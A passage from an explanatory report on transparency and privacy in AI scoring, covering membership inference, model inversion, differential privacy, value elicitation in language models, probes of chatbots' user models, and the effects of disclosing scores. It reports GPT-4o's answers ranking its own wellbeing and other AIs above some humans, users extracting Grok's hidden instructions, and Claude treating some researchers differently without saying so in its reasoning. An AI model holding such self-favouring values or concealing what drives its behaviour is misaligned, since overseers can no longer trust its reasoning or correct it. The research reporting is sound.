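Software can also invent a person for the explanation instead of copying a real one. This makes real people harder to recognise, but the invented ones still resemble the training data. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and Lautraite, 2026) showed that attackers can use a set of counterfactuals to infer who was in the training data without access to the model, which earlier attacks usually had to query. Counterfactuals vary a lot in how much they leak. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, an attack based on the distance between a person's record and their counterfactual found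 about 5% of the members in a home loan dataset while misidentifying 1% of non-members as members. In several tests on census and diabetes data, the same approach did little better than guessing.

Counterfactuals can also expose a rule that an organisation is trying to keep secret. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bank that reveals its income threshold by telling a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000. Someone who collects enough of these answers can build a copy of the model. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,000 queries on census data produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. For some simpler models, such as decision trees, attackers can recover the rule exactly. An office that keeps its points table secret but explains every decision may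 therefore give neighbours what they need to work backwards from its decisions.

### Model inversion

Model inversion means reconstructing facts about a person from a model's outputs. The neighbour's subtraction is a very simple case, and a detailed explanation makes the job easier. Suppose Anna's letter lists how much each fact raised or lowered her score compared with the average claimant's. For a points table, the calculation is

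contribution = weight × (Anna's value − average value)

If the average claimant has missed half an appointment and the letter lists a contribution of 1 point for missed appointments, anyone can rearrange the formula to work out that Anna missed 0.5 + 1 ÷ 2 = 1 appointment, even though the letter doesn't include that number.

Contributions of this kind are examples of Shapley values, which many explanation tools calculate. More complicated models have no such simple formula, but attackers can estimate one. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Luo and colleagues sent their own records to machine learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, learned how the explanations changed with the facts, and used this to infer other people's facts from their explanations. The results were more reliable for facts that had more influence on the model's output. The attacker must obtain the other person's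 explanation, for example through a leak or because the person shared it, but that person need not have been in the training data.

### Defences and what they cost

Using fewer inputs is the simplest defence. If the office drops addiction treatment from the table, nobody can deduce it from a flag. Anna's score falls to 7, so the office no longer flags her. But the office also loses whatever help the fact gave in finding fraud. With complex models, dropping an input may not be enough. In one study from the review by Oksuz and colleagues, researchers inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other facts were correlated with it.

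The office could instead publish coarser weights, such as "low", "medium" and "high". The neighbour could no longer be sure that a move and a missed appointment fall short of the threshold. But Anna also couldn't be sure whether correcting a wrong address would clear her.

A third option is to make the outcome less informative by also investigating some people at random. A neighbour who saw an investigator visit Anna could then no longer be sure that the office had flagged her. Suppose 5% of claimants with the same move and missed appointment have had treatment, and the office visits 5% of the others at random. A neighbour who inferred treatment from a visit would be right only 51% of the time. More honest people would be investigated, though the office could also use the results for its error profile.

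The usual defence for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can change the result much. For any set of possible results,

Pr(result with Anna's record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When ε is 0.1, including Anna's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from that allowance. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) applied this guarantee to explanations. Its method uses a set of real records to fit a simple model around the case being explained, and adds noise at every step.

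The noise makes explanations worse. On about 1.5 million census records, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 made the average loss of quality about 22 times larger, although the loss was still small. On film reviews, with ε at about 0.1, the method's five most influential words included an average of 3.9 of LIME's top five. Each new explanation also uses up some of the total privacy allowance, although Patel and colleagues found a way to use less of it by reusing earlier explanations.

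An organisation can also add the noise while training the model, but then the decisions themselves get worse. One film review model was right 83.6% of the time without privacy protection, 81% with ε at 10, and 52% with ε at 0.5.

Small groups are likely to lose the most in explanation quality. In an experiment on census data by Patel and colleagues, explaining cases scattered across the data used up more of the privacy allowance than explaining cases from one crowded part. If each person gets the same allowance, someone with few similar people in the data can expect a worse explanation. The experiment compared dense and sparse data rather than ethnic groups, but members of small minorities are often in the sparse parts. Noise can also distort plain counts of small groups. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which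 differential privacy reduced the recorded population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average.

Differential privacy also doesn't stop Anna's neighbour. It limits what people can learn from her presence in the training data, but his arithmetic works even if she was never in that data. Differential privacy doesn't protect her explanation letter from model inversion either. To address that risk, Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating the letters as sensitive records, with restricted access and limited retention.

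Some newer defences against membership inference seem to have smaller drawbacks. One study in their review trimmed, masked or added noise to explanations of image models, which reduced the leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. Because that figure is an average, the loss could still be much larger for small groups.

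## What judgments about people appear when a language model's values are read out?

Every scoring system described so far has a rule that its owner could print out, including Rotterdam's, with its 500 trees. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no list of weights on people. Its developers train it to predict the next word in large amounts of text, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly. Nobody decides how much a person's nationality or income should count. If the model treats people differently on those grounds, the cause is spread over billions of parameters, and a reader would learn nothing from a printout of them.

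OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude are published descriptions of how the companies intend their models to behave, and outsiders can hold the companies to them. But these documents are closer to a benefits office's promise to treat claimants fairly than to the points table it uses to assess them, because a statement of intentions can't show whether training achieved them.

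Researchers therefore have to study the judgments indirectly. They can ask a model thousands of questions and work out what values would explain its answers, which has mostly revealed judgments about groups, such as nationalities and religions. They can also measure the model's internal activity during a conversation, which reveals judgments about the person it is talking to.

### Exchange rates between lives

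In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the answers waver. The predicted chance that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is

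P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples went round in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

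To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved as well as the group they belonged to. For most groups, the utility of saving N people closely followed a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here a measures how much the number of people matters, and b differs from group to group. Setting the utilities of two groups equal gives an exchange rate. If both groups have the same a, then

people in group X per person in group Y = e^((b_Y − b_X) ÷ a)

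Answers from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about 10 American lives, and that one atheist life was worth about 10 Christian lives. They also ranked American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. In another comparison, which measured the wellbeing of specific individuals in years of healthy life, GPT-4o's answers put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

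GPT-4o's exchange rates resemble the points the benefits office uses to decide whom to investigate, but nobody uses the rates to decide whom to save. They are a researcher's summary of answers to hypothetical questions, so their usefulness depends on whether other questions would give similar results.

### How much the figures depend on the question

The formula makes the rates unstable. A rate of 10 to 1 requires a gap between the two b values of about 2.3 times a, and halving that gap lowers the rate to 3.2 to 1. If a model's answers hardly depend on how many people are saved, a is small, and a slight difference between the groups' b values produces a very large rate.

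The wording was also ambiguous, because the model was asked which state of the world it would prefer without being told that the people in the other option would die. Its answer might therefore reflect which option was better news. A rescue could be more welcome news from a country with poor health care, even if lives there were not worth more. In a rerun with GPT-4o that explicitly mentioned the deaths, one Japanese life was equivalent to 1.7 American lives, compared with 6.2 under the original wording.

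Models can be very sensitive to wording in general. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), rewording a choice in a logically equivalent way raised the share of answers picking one option from 4.3% to 68.8%.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same countries using a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, which let the model rate two groups as equal. GPT-4o valued lives in all the countries equally. Without the midpoint, its answers ranked the countries in a hierarchy.

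The forced choice probably didn't invent the hierarchy, but revealed a weak, consistent preference that GPT-4o didn't show when it could answer "equal". The exchange-rate formula then magnified that preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Asking each question in both orders turns these habits into an even split, so a model with no preference should come out with equal utilities. GPT-4o's preference would matter more in a program that has to rank patients for treatment than in a chatbot answering ordinary questions, which can nearly always say "equal".

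The original study tested the effect of wording by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and surrounding them with software logs. The utilities stayed strongly correlated after each change. But a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even when similar outcomes swap ranks, because rewording rarely changes the order of outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid.

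In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic change. They presented the choices to five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of 10 into about 4 or 25.

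The models also compared 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with rankings that differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, against 15 of 60 for the smallest model. All five models favoured richer countries more than usual when answering the bare question and poorer countries more than usual when writing a video script. An audit that uses only bare questions would therefore make these models look more favourable to richer countries than they usually are.

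In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and compared lives by race and sex. The same objections apply to the resulting exchange rates.

It is also unclear how much the fitted values affect what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but these were still stated choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first fitted each model's utilities for outcomes involving countries, religions, animals and policies. It then gave the models real tasks and told them that doing well would bring about a certain outcome, such as saving people from a particular country or enacting a particular policy. The models' stated preferences failed to act as incentives on these tasks.

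A headline saying that an AI values Christians a tenth as much as atheists can offend or frighten a great many people, and it is much weaker evidence of unequal treatment than the French benefits fund's weights were. The results are still worth releasing, because developers can use them to decide what to investigate. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with those votes rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But a single exchange rate is misleading on its own, so anyone who publishes one should also publish how much it varies with the wording and the task, and whether it disappears when the model can answer "equal".

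### Reading what a chatbot infers about its user

While a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These depend on the text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training. If the activations carry information about who is writing, a researcher may be able to extract a user model, meaning what the language model infers about that person.

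Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, read out judgments about users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot whose parameters anyone can download. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played, say, an older adult or someone with little schooling. After each conversation they added a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", and recorded 5,120 of the chatbot's activations at the end of that sentence.

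They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each category. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the same formula as the French benefits score. Unlike the French weights, which apply to facts such as income, a probe's weights apply to numbers that mean nothing individually. On invented conversations held back from training, the probes were right between 94% and 98% of the time.

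A probe might pick up information that the chatbot never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations to see if the answers changed. In one case, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

They built these tools into TalkTuner, a chat page with a panel that shows the four inferences and lets the user correct them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the inferences about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check that inference.

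The 78% is less impressive given who took part. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, and at least 17 were adults under 65. Somebody who guessed "college-educated adult woman" every time would have been right at least 82% of the time. TalkTuner wasn't given this information and started each conversation with every trait marked "unknown", but the study can't show how well it would do with a more varied group.

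The readings were also less accurate for women than for men, at 58.6% against 70.4% averaged over all turns, though with 11 women and 8 men this difference is only tentative. One woman said she felt a little offended at not being understood. A man kept getting suggestions for dresses and could see from the panel that the system had classified him as a woman.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them. Seven worried about privacy, including three who thought advertisers might use the information. Even so, participants rated their desire to see the user model at an average of 6.1 out of 7. One woman explained that if the user model was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it. She got better answers after setting her gender to male, and was sad that the best settings did not match her.

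Without the panel, she could not easily have discovered this. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which personal traits a chatbot could infer from them. Participants did only slightly better than chance. Nearly half expressed concern once they learned the answer. When participants rewrote the texts to block the inference, they succeeded only 28% of the time.

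Showing people their own user model is one of the safer kinds of disclosure because it reveals nothing about anyone else. But a panel that displays the model's inferences turns unlabelled numbers, which the company may never look at, into a readable statement about someone's class or gender. A housemate looking at the screen can read that statement, and if the company also stores it, the company has created a new sensitive record.

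### Smaller and more readable profiles

A record of a language model's judgments about a person could be very small. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed a model's inferences about a user into 128 numbers, 32 times fewer than the activations they started from. The inferences covered 13 traits, including gender, income, political orientation and emotional state.

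The method uses two copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation, and a small add-on compresses its activations into 128 numbers. The second copy receives those numbers and a multiple-choice question, such as what the user's income level is, but doesn't see the conversation. Training adjusts the add-on until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when it has read the whole conversation. Because the second copy gets information about the conversation only through the 128 numbers, they have to contain what the model inferred about the user.

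The researchers tested this on three models with about 7,000 conversations. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts every category equally. For one of the models, probes scored 0.70 on the full activations and 0.67 on the 128 numbers, and the drop was about as small for the other two. At two bytes per number, a profile takes up 256 bytes, so profiles of a million users would take up 256 MB.

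A reading counts as correct here if it matches the model's own answer about the user, even if that answer is wrong. Holmov and colleagues stress that the inferences may be inaccurate or stereotyped. They warn that others could misuse the method to profile people, and say that nobody should use the extracted numbers to make decisions about individuals. A company that ignored this warning would have scores much like Rotterdam's, but no investigation records to test them against.

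The study also gives a reason to distrust probes trained on artificial examples. Probes trained on prompts that stated or hinted at a trait scored 0.98 or higher on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on conversations without such cues. TalkTuner's training conversations were richer than these prompts but also artificial, and its accuracy fell too when real people used it.

All three models had a default user. Averaged over all the conversations, this user was a middle-income European man with no political leaning, although only the reading that he meant no harm had high confidence. Such a default could make mistakes more common for women, as they were in the TalkTuner study, but that study used a different model and nobody has tested the connection.

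Probes can find only the traits that researchers think to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by training one copy of Anthropic's model Claude to describe activations in ordinary words. A second copy reconstructs the activations from the description alone, and the description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The descriptions mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation reveals them.

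The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had been left in another language.

But the descriptions can include plainly false claims, such as naming a king who does not appear in the text. The researchers trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring points in a conversation. That is good enough for generating ideas to check by other means, but it would be a poor basis for telling anyone what a chatbot had concluded about a particular person, since the description might contain an error the chatbot never made.

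### Filters and instructions that name people

Companies also add their own rules on top of what a model learns, and some of these rules name individuals. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write one of a handful of names. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the most widely discussed name by mistake, and ChatGPT began to write it again. OpenAI did not publish a list of the other names.

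At least two of the names matched people ChatGPT had falsely accused of serious wrongdoing. One was an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot described him as a convicted criminal. Another was an American law professor it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. The filter seems to have been a crude way to stop the chatbot from repeating such claims.

Publishing the list would undo some of that protection. Readers would wonder what each person had done to get on it, and a search would lead them to the false accusation. They might also assume that the person had something to hide. Anyone who knew a listed name could also put it in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarising it. But keeping the list secret harms people who share a listed name, because the filter blocks their name too and they don't know why the chatbot won't write it. OpenAI could publish the number of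 names and its reasons for adding one, and let people ask about their own name, without releasing the list.

The case for publication was much stronger with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users got it to reveal an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without approval. Users had good reason to want to know that the instruction shielded xAI's owner and the president from criticism. Like the label for Musk's account in Twitter's code, it contained nothing private about either man. In May 2025, after another unauthorised change, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions.

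Published instructions don't cover what a model has learned about named people in training. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, including celebrities, ordinary Americans and well-known AI researchers. For the AI researchers, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. Individual differences were larger. When users made borderline requests, Claude treated one well-known researcher as suspicious 14 percentage points more often than an ordinary user, and another 7 points less often. Claude mentioned who the user was in under 1% of the reasoning checked, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the pattern.

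Zhong and colleagues published a ranking of all 280 identities, with real names for the famous ones. Readers can look up which researchers Claude treats with more suspicion, even though these people had no part in the requests. The names help other researchers repeat the test, and the people named are public figures. For anyone less well known, reporting the size of the differences and the kinds of people affected would have been enough.

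## Can more openness leave the people judged worse off?

Writers use the phrase "transparency paradox" for several different problems, not all of which concern the people an AI system judges. *The AI Transparency Paradox* (Burt, 2019) warns companies that disclosing how their AI works creates security and legal risks, because attackers and people who want to sue can use the information. These risks fall mostly on the company, but an attack that extracts personal facts from a model also affects the people judged.

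The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the phrase in 2011 about privacy notices. A notice that people can understand leaves out details that matter, while a complete one is too long and complicated to follow. Scoring rules have the same difficulty. The invented benefits office could tell claimants that it considers their "housing and health history", but that would hide the 8 points for addiction treatment. Rotterdam could have published all 500 decision trees, but hardly any welfare recipient could have followed them.

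In 2012 the management scholar Ethan Bernstein reported that workers in a Chinese phone factory performed worse when managers could watch them. His finding is about people who change their behaviour because others can see them, so it applies directly to publishing scores. It applies less to publishing a rule, which lets the people judged see what the organisation is doing.

### The stereotype argument

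Publishing a rule can still hurt people, including some whom the organisation has never scored. In *Transparent predictions* (2013), Tal Zarsky discussed how governments predict who will break the law, and warned that disclosure can create harmful stereotypes. John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. An increase in prejudice and stereotyping is bad.
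2. Publishing the details of a predictive system could cause such an increase.
3. Publishing those details is therefore bad.

The second step depends on how people read statistics, and Danaher describes two mistakes they tend to make. One is to apply a finding to behavior it doesn't cover. If a tax office found that law professors who write about transparency were more likely to evade tax, people might suspect those professors of other crimes too. The other is to treat a correlation as a fact about someone's character. If people heard that New Yorkers evade tax more often, they might decide that a particular New Yorker is dishonest.

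The benefits office's table could lead readers to make both mistakes. Suppose 2% of all claimants commit fraud, and 6% of those who have had addiction treatment do. Then 94% of the claimants who have had treatment are honest, although their fraud rate is three times the overall rate, which might seem to justify a heavy weight. A reader who sees only "8 points" can't tell how few of them commit fraud.

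A published rule can also create suspicion of people nobody had thought of as a group. Danaher imagines a system that links terrorism to names ending in "y". In the benefits office's table, the equivalent is people who have recently moved house. Unlike many ethnic minorities and disabled people, recent movers have no organisations to speak for them. Danaher also points out that publishing some criteria, such as traits a person is born with, would be little help to cheats. For those criteria, stereotyping is a more serious objection to publication than gaming.

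The conclusion is too strong, however. If publication could increase prejudice, that harm should be weighed against the benefits, and Danaher accepts that there may be some. He also mentions another remedy, teaching the public about statistics and their own biases, though he suspects many governments would find secrecy easier. His examples are hypothetical, and he cites no direct test, which would measure people's opinions of a group before and after they read a real scoring rule.

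### What secrecy leaves in place

If the benefits office hides its table, Anna still gets 8 points for addiction treatment and an investigator may still visit her. Her landlord can't read that the state distrusts people like her, but the distrust continues. In the Dutch student grants case, secrecy did not protect students with a non-European migration background from more than ten years of unequal treatment.

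In a more recent American example, the insurer UnitedHealth used a system called nH Predict in decisions about care after a hospital stay. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, patients lost coverage for nursing and rehabilitation that their own doctors considered necessary, and a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the system came into use. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the system. In March 2026, a federal court ordered it to hand over internal documents. The secrecy made the denials harder to contest, though it may have spared some patients embarrassment.

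Disclosure can even make prejudice easier to find in a computer system than in a human official, who may hide it or be unaware of it. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, points out that a computer system has explicit inputs and an explicit outcome to predict, and that regulators could demand to see both. *The Racist Algorithm* calls for organisations to disclose the results as well as the inputs.

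Disclosing the inputs doesn't avoid Zarsky's problem, because the list of inputs names the groups, but disclosing the results could reduce it. If the benefits office published the 8 points together with the fact that 94% of claimants treated for addiction were honest, readers would have less excuse for treating all these claimants as cheats.

How well this reply works depends partly on how much sympathy a group can expect. When the French benefits fund's weights became public, campaigners took up the cause of disabled people who work, and the fund had to defend its choices in court. Publication may have stigmatized those claimants, but it also gave them a chance of better treatment. Recovering addicts might get less support, because many voters could read the benefits office's table and approve of it. They would then face the stigma as well as the 8 points, unless a court or a regulator stepped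 in.

### People who learn their own scores

Disclosing individual scores has effects that publishing a rule does not. A person may behave differently once she knows her score, and others may treat her differently once they know it. An accurate score can have both effects, but an inaccurate one can also lead her to act in ways she otherwise wouldn't have.

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 people recruited online, who played borrowers in a game. An investor has 10 units of money, each worth 10 US cents, and either keeps or invests all of them. If the investor invests, the borrower receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing. The investor gains only if the borrower returns more than 10.

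Before the game, the borrowers answered a questionnaire. A computer model used 12 facts from it to predict whether each would return more than 10 units. In earlier tests on students, the model had been right 63% of the time. Borrowers had to state what they would repay under each possible prediction before learning their own. This showed how the same person would react to a favourable and an unfavourable score, with real money at stake.

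The researchers varied who knew the prediction. Some borrowers learned that the investor had seen it before investing, and others learned that the investor had not. The researchers told two more groups that the prediction came from human experts in behavioural science. A control group heard nothing about predictions and repaid an average of 12.15 units. The table shows the average repayment in the other groups.

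| Source of the prediction | Did the investor know it? | Predicted to repay over 10 | Predicted to repay 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer model | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Computer model | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |

Repayments moved towards the prediction in every group, though by very little when the investor had ignored an unfavourable prediction from experts. Whether the investor knew about a favourable prediction made no real difference. When the computer's prediction was unfavourable, borrowers repaid less if the investor had seen it and invested anyway.

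Bauer and Gill asked the borrowers how much they thought the investor expected back. The control group's average guess was 12.56 units. Borrowers with an unfavourable computer prediction guessed 9.14 if the investor had not seen it and 5.79 if the investor had. The researchers suggest two explanations. Borrowers may use the score as an anchor, or starting point, for judging what others expect of them. When an investor ignores a bad score, the borrower may also decide that the investor doesn't much mind losing money and use that as an excuse to be selfish.

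The excuse no longer seemed to work when the bad prediction came from human experts. Borrowers believed that investors trusted experts more than the computer, so they may have seen an investor who overruled the experts as genuinely kind. In fact, investors expected the experts and the computer to be about equally accurate.

The researchers classified borrowers by a survey question about how readily they return favours, so that they could tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Borrowers who readily return favours repaid 13.73 units without a prediction, but only 9.49 when the computer wrongly predicted they would be selfish and the investor knew of the prediction. Less generous borrowers repaid 9.41 without a prediction and 12.46 when the computer wrongly predicted they would be generous. Correct predictions had no significant effect on either type.

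This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term that *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* traces to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1948 defined it as a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it true. In the game, disclosure made the model look more accurate without improving it. On a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, its score rose from 0.567 in the control group to 0.603 among borrowers who knew that the investor had seen their computer prediction. An audit of a real system after such a change would find fewer errors, and retraining the system on the new behaviour could reinforce its original mistakes.

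The survey question is only a rough guide to which scores were wrong, because it matched the control group's behaviour just 63.4% of the time. Privately learning an unfavourable score also had a weak effect across all borrowers, and the effect was clear only among those the computer misjudged. The game lasted one round, with about three dollars at stake.

The borrowers were not worse off either, since anyone who repaid less kept more. In ordinary life the harm would come later. An employee who makes less effort after being told that a computer predicted poor work ends up with a poor record that looks like her own doing. Mistaken predictions in a person's favour could have the opposite effect, as they did for the less generous borrowers.

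Bauer and Gill suggest that organisations tell people a score is only a probability, explain why a decision-maker overruled it, and let people correct their data before the system calculates anything. They do not conclude that organisations should hide scores. Some TalkTuner participants felt uncomfortable seeing what a chatbot had inferred about them, and Bauer and Gill's suggestions would not necessarily remove that discomfort.

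### People whose scores others can see

In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024) studied scores that other people could look up. A social scoring system grades people's general conduct in order to influence it. They ran a small one in a Munich laboratory and analysed the results of 148 people, mostly students, who played in groups of four.

In each round, the computer paired the players at random and gave each 10 units. One player could send money to the other, the amount grew on the way, and the recipient decided how much to return. Everyone began with a grade of A. Recipients who returned less than a fair share lost points and could fall as far as E. A sender could ask for the recipient's grade before deciding how much to send.

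One version of the system told players only their own grade. The transparent version also showed them their exact points, from 0 to 1,000, and the range of points for each grade. In both versions, senders could see a recipient's grade but not the points behind it. The experiment therefore tested the effect of knowing more about how a grading system works, rather than the effect of seeing grades at all. A third version had no grades and gave players only reminders to be fair.

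By most measures, players did better under the transparent system. On average they sent 7.92 units, compared with 6.41 under the opaque one, and returned 67% of what they received instead of 59%. Groups earned more, and earnings within each group were more equal. Players also considered the system fairer and more legitimate.

But senders were harder on people with poor grades. After accounting for players' experiences and backgrounds, the researchers estimated how much less a sender gave to someone with a lower grade than to someone with an A:

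| Recipient's grade | Opaque system | Transparent system |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.0 units less | 2.8 units less |
| C | 3.5 units less | 6.7 units less |
| D | 4.7 units less | 6.4 units less |

Senders could give at most 10 units, so a person with a C lost most of what an A would have brought them. Loefflad and colleagues think players who understood the grades felt more confident about acting on them. In the opaque version, senders treated people with the same grade much less consistently.

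Fewer people received poor grades under the transparent system, where most players still had an A at the end. Under the opaque system, only 31% ended with an A, and a third had a D or an E. Openness about the grading seems to have helped many people avoid a bad grade but made the consequences worse for those who got one. The estimates for C and D in the transparent version are based on fewer cases, because there were fewer players with those grades to meet.

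These grades accurately recorded how players had treated others in the game, so system errors did not cause the punishment of low scorers. Some readers will think the punishment was deserved, since a player who understands the rules and still keeps the money has given others a reason for caution. That argument would not apply to Anna, whose score counts against her for having been ill. It is also weaker when a grade affects unrelated parts of someone's life. In an earlier experiment by Loefflad and Grossklags, using scores outside their original context led people with good scores and people with bad ones to disagree strongly about the system.

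Players in the opaque version who suffered more for a low grade tended to see the system as less legitimate. The researchers found no such link in the transparent version. Openness may have persuaded low scorers that the system treated them fairly, but it could also make a harsh system easier to accept, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody is being harmed.

### The Los Angeles teacher ratings

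The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns a simple statistical score that most people would not call AI. In August 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* published ratings of about 6,000 teachers by name, according to Education Next's *Improving the Evaluation of Teachers*. The newspaper had analysed about 1.5 million student records. Its stated purpose, according to The Hechinger Report's *Grading the teachers*, was to identify the most effective teachers, so that others could copy their work, and the less effective ones.

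The ratings used a method called value-added analysis, which predicts each pupil's test result from last year's result and other information, then checks whether the teacher's pupils did better or worse than predicted. In simplified form,

value added = average of (actual result − predicted result)

The newspaper divided the teachers into five equal groups, from "least effective" to "most effective", so a fifth of them had to be labelled "least effective" however good they all were. The teachers had never seen such scores before, and now their colleagues, neighbours and pupils' parents could look up the scores online.

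Many of the ratings changed when Briggs and Domingue reanalysed the data with a different statistical model in *Due Diligence and the Evaluation of Teachers* (2011). According to a summary by the teachers' union NYSUT, *L.A. Times teacher rankings deeply flawed, new report finds*, only 60.8% of teachers kept the same rating for maths, and 46.4% for reading. Chance alone would give about 20%, so the ratings did contain information. But if a parent read that a teacher was "less effective" at teaching reading, a different model could easily have changed that label. Briggs and Domingue called the research "demonstrably inadequate" as a basis for the rankings.

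The newspaper had published ratings only for teachers who had taught at least 60 pupils with usable test results. This created a natural experiment, because teachers just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike apart from the publicity. *The Effects of Making Performance Information Public* (Bergman and Hill, 2015) compared teachers within 19 pupils of the cutoff to see who was in their classes the following year.

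Publication brought stronger pupils to highly rated teachers. For a teacher whose value-added score was one standard deviation higher, it raised incoming pupils' previous maths results by 0.26 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 60th, and their previous English results by 0.18. The same comparison showed no significant effect in the year before publication. The shift was strongest where a teacher scored much better than colleagues teaching the same grade in the same school. Parents may have asked for those teachers, or schools may have moved pupils on their own initiative. Either way, weaker pupils were less likely to get the teachers the newspaper had rated highly.

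The effect on teaching is harder to establish, because ratings depend partly on luck. A teacher who scores badly after an unlucky year will probably do better the next year even if nobody publishes the ratings. Bergman and Hill found this pattern in the year before publication, when low-rated teachers improved and high-rated ones declined. They argue that most of the effect of luck disappears within a year, and that the ratings were more than a year old when they were published.

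On that basis, they estimated that pupils of the lowest-rated teachers gained about 0.05 standard deviations in maths and English over the two years after publication, while pupils of the highest-rated teachers lost 0.07 in maths and 0.04 in English. A gain of 0.05 would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The school district also gave teachers its own scores during this period, so the newspaper's publication may not explain all of these changes. The first-year effects on pupils' results had disappeared by the following year.

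Pope (2019), in *The effect of teacher ratings on teacher performance*, compared teachers before and after the ratings were released, using the timing of the release to account for luck. He also found that results improved for pupils of low-rated teachers, but he saw little or no change for pupils of high-rated teachers. Unlike Bergman and Hill, he found no evidence that the mix of pupils in classes changed.

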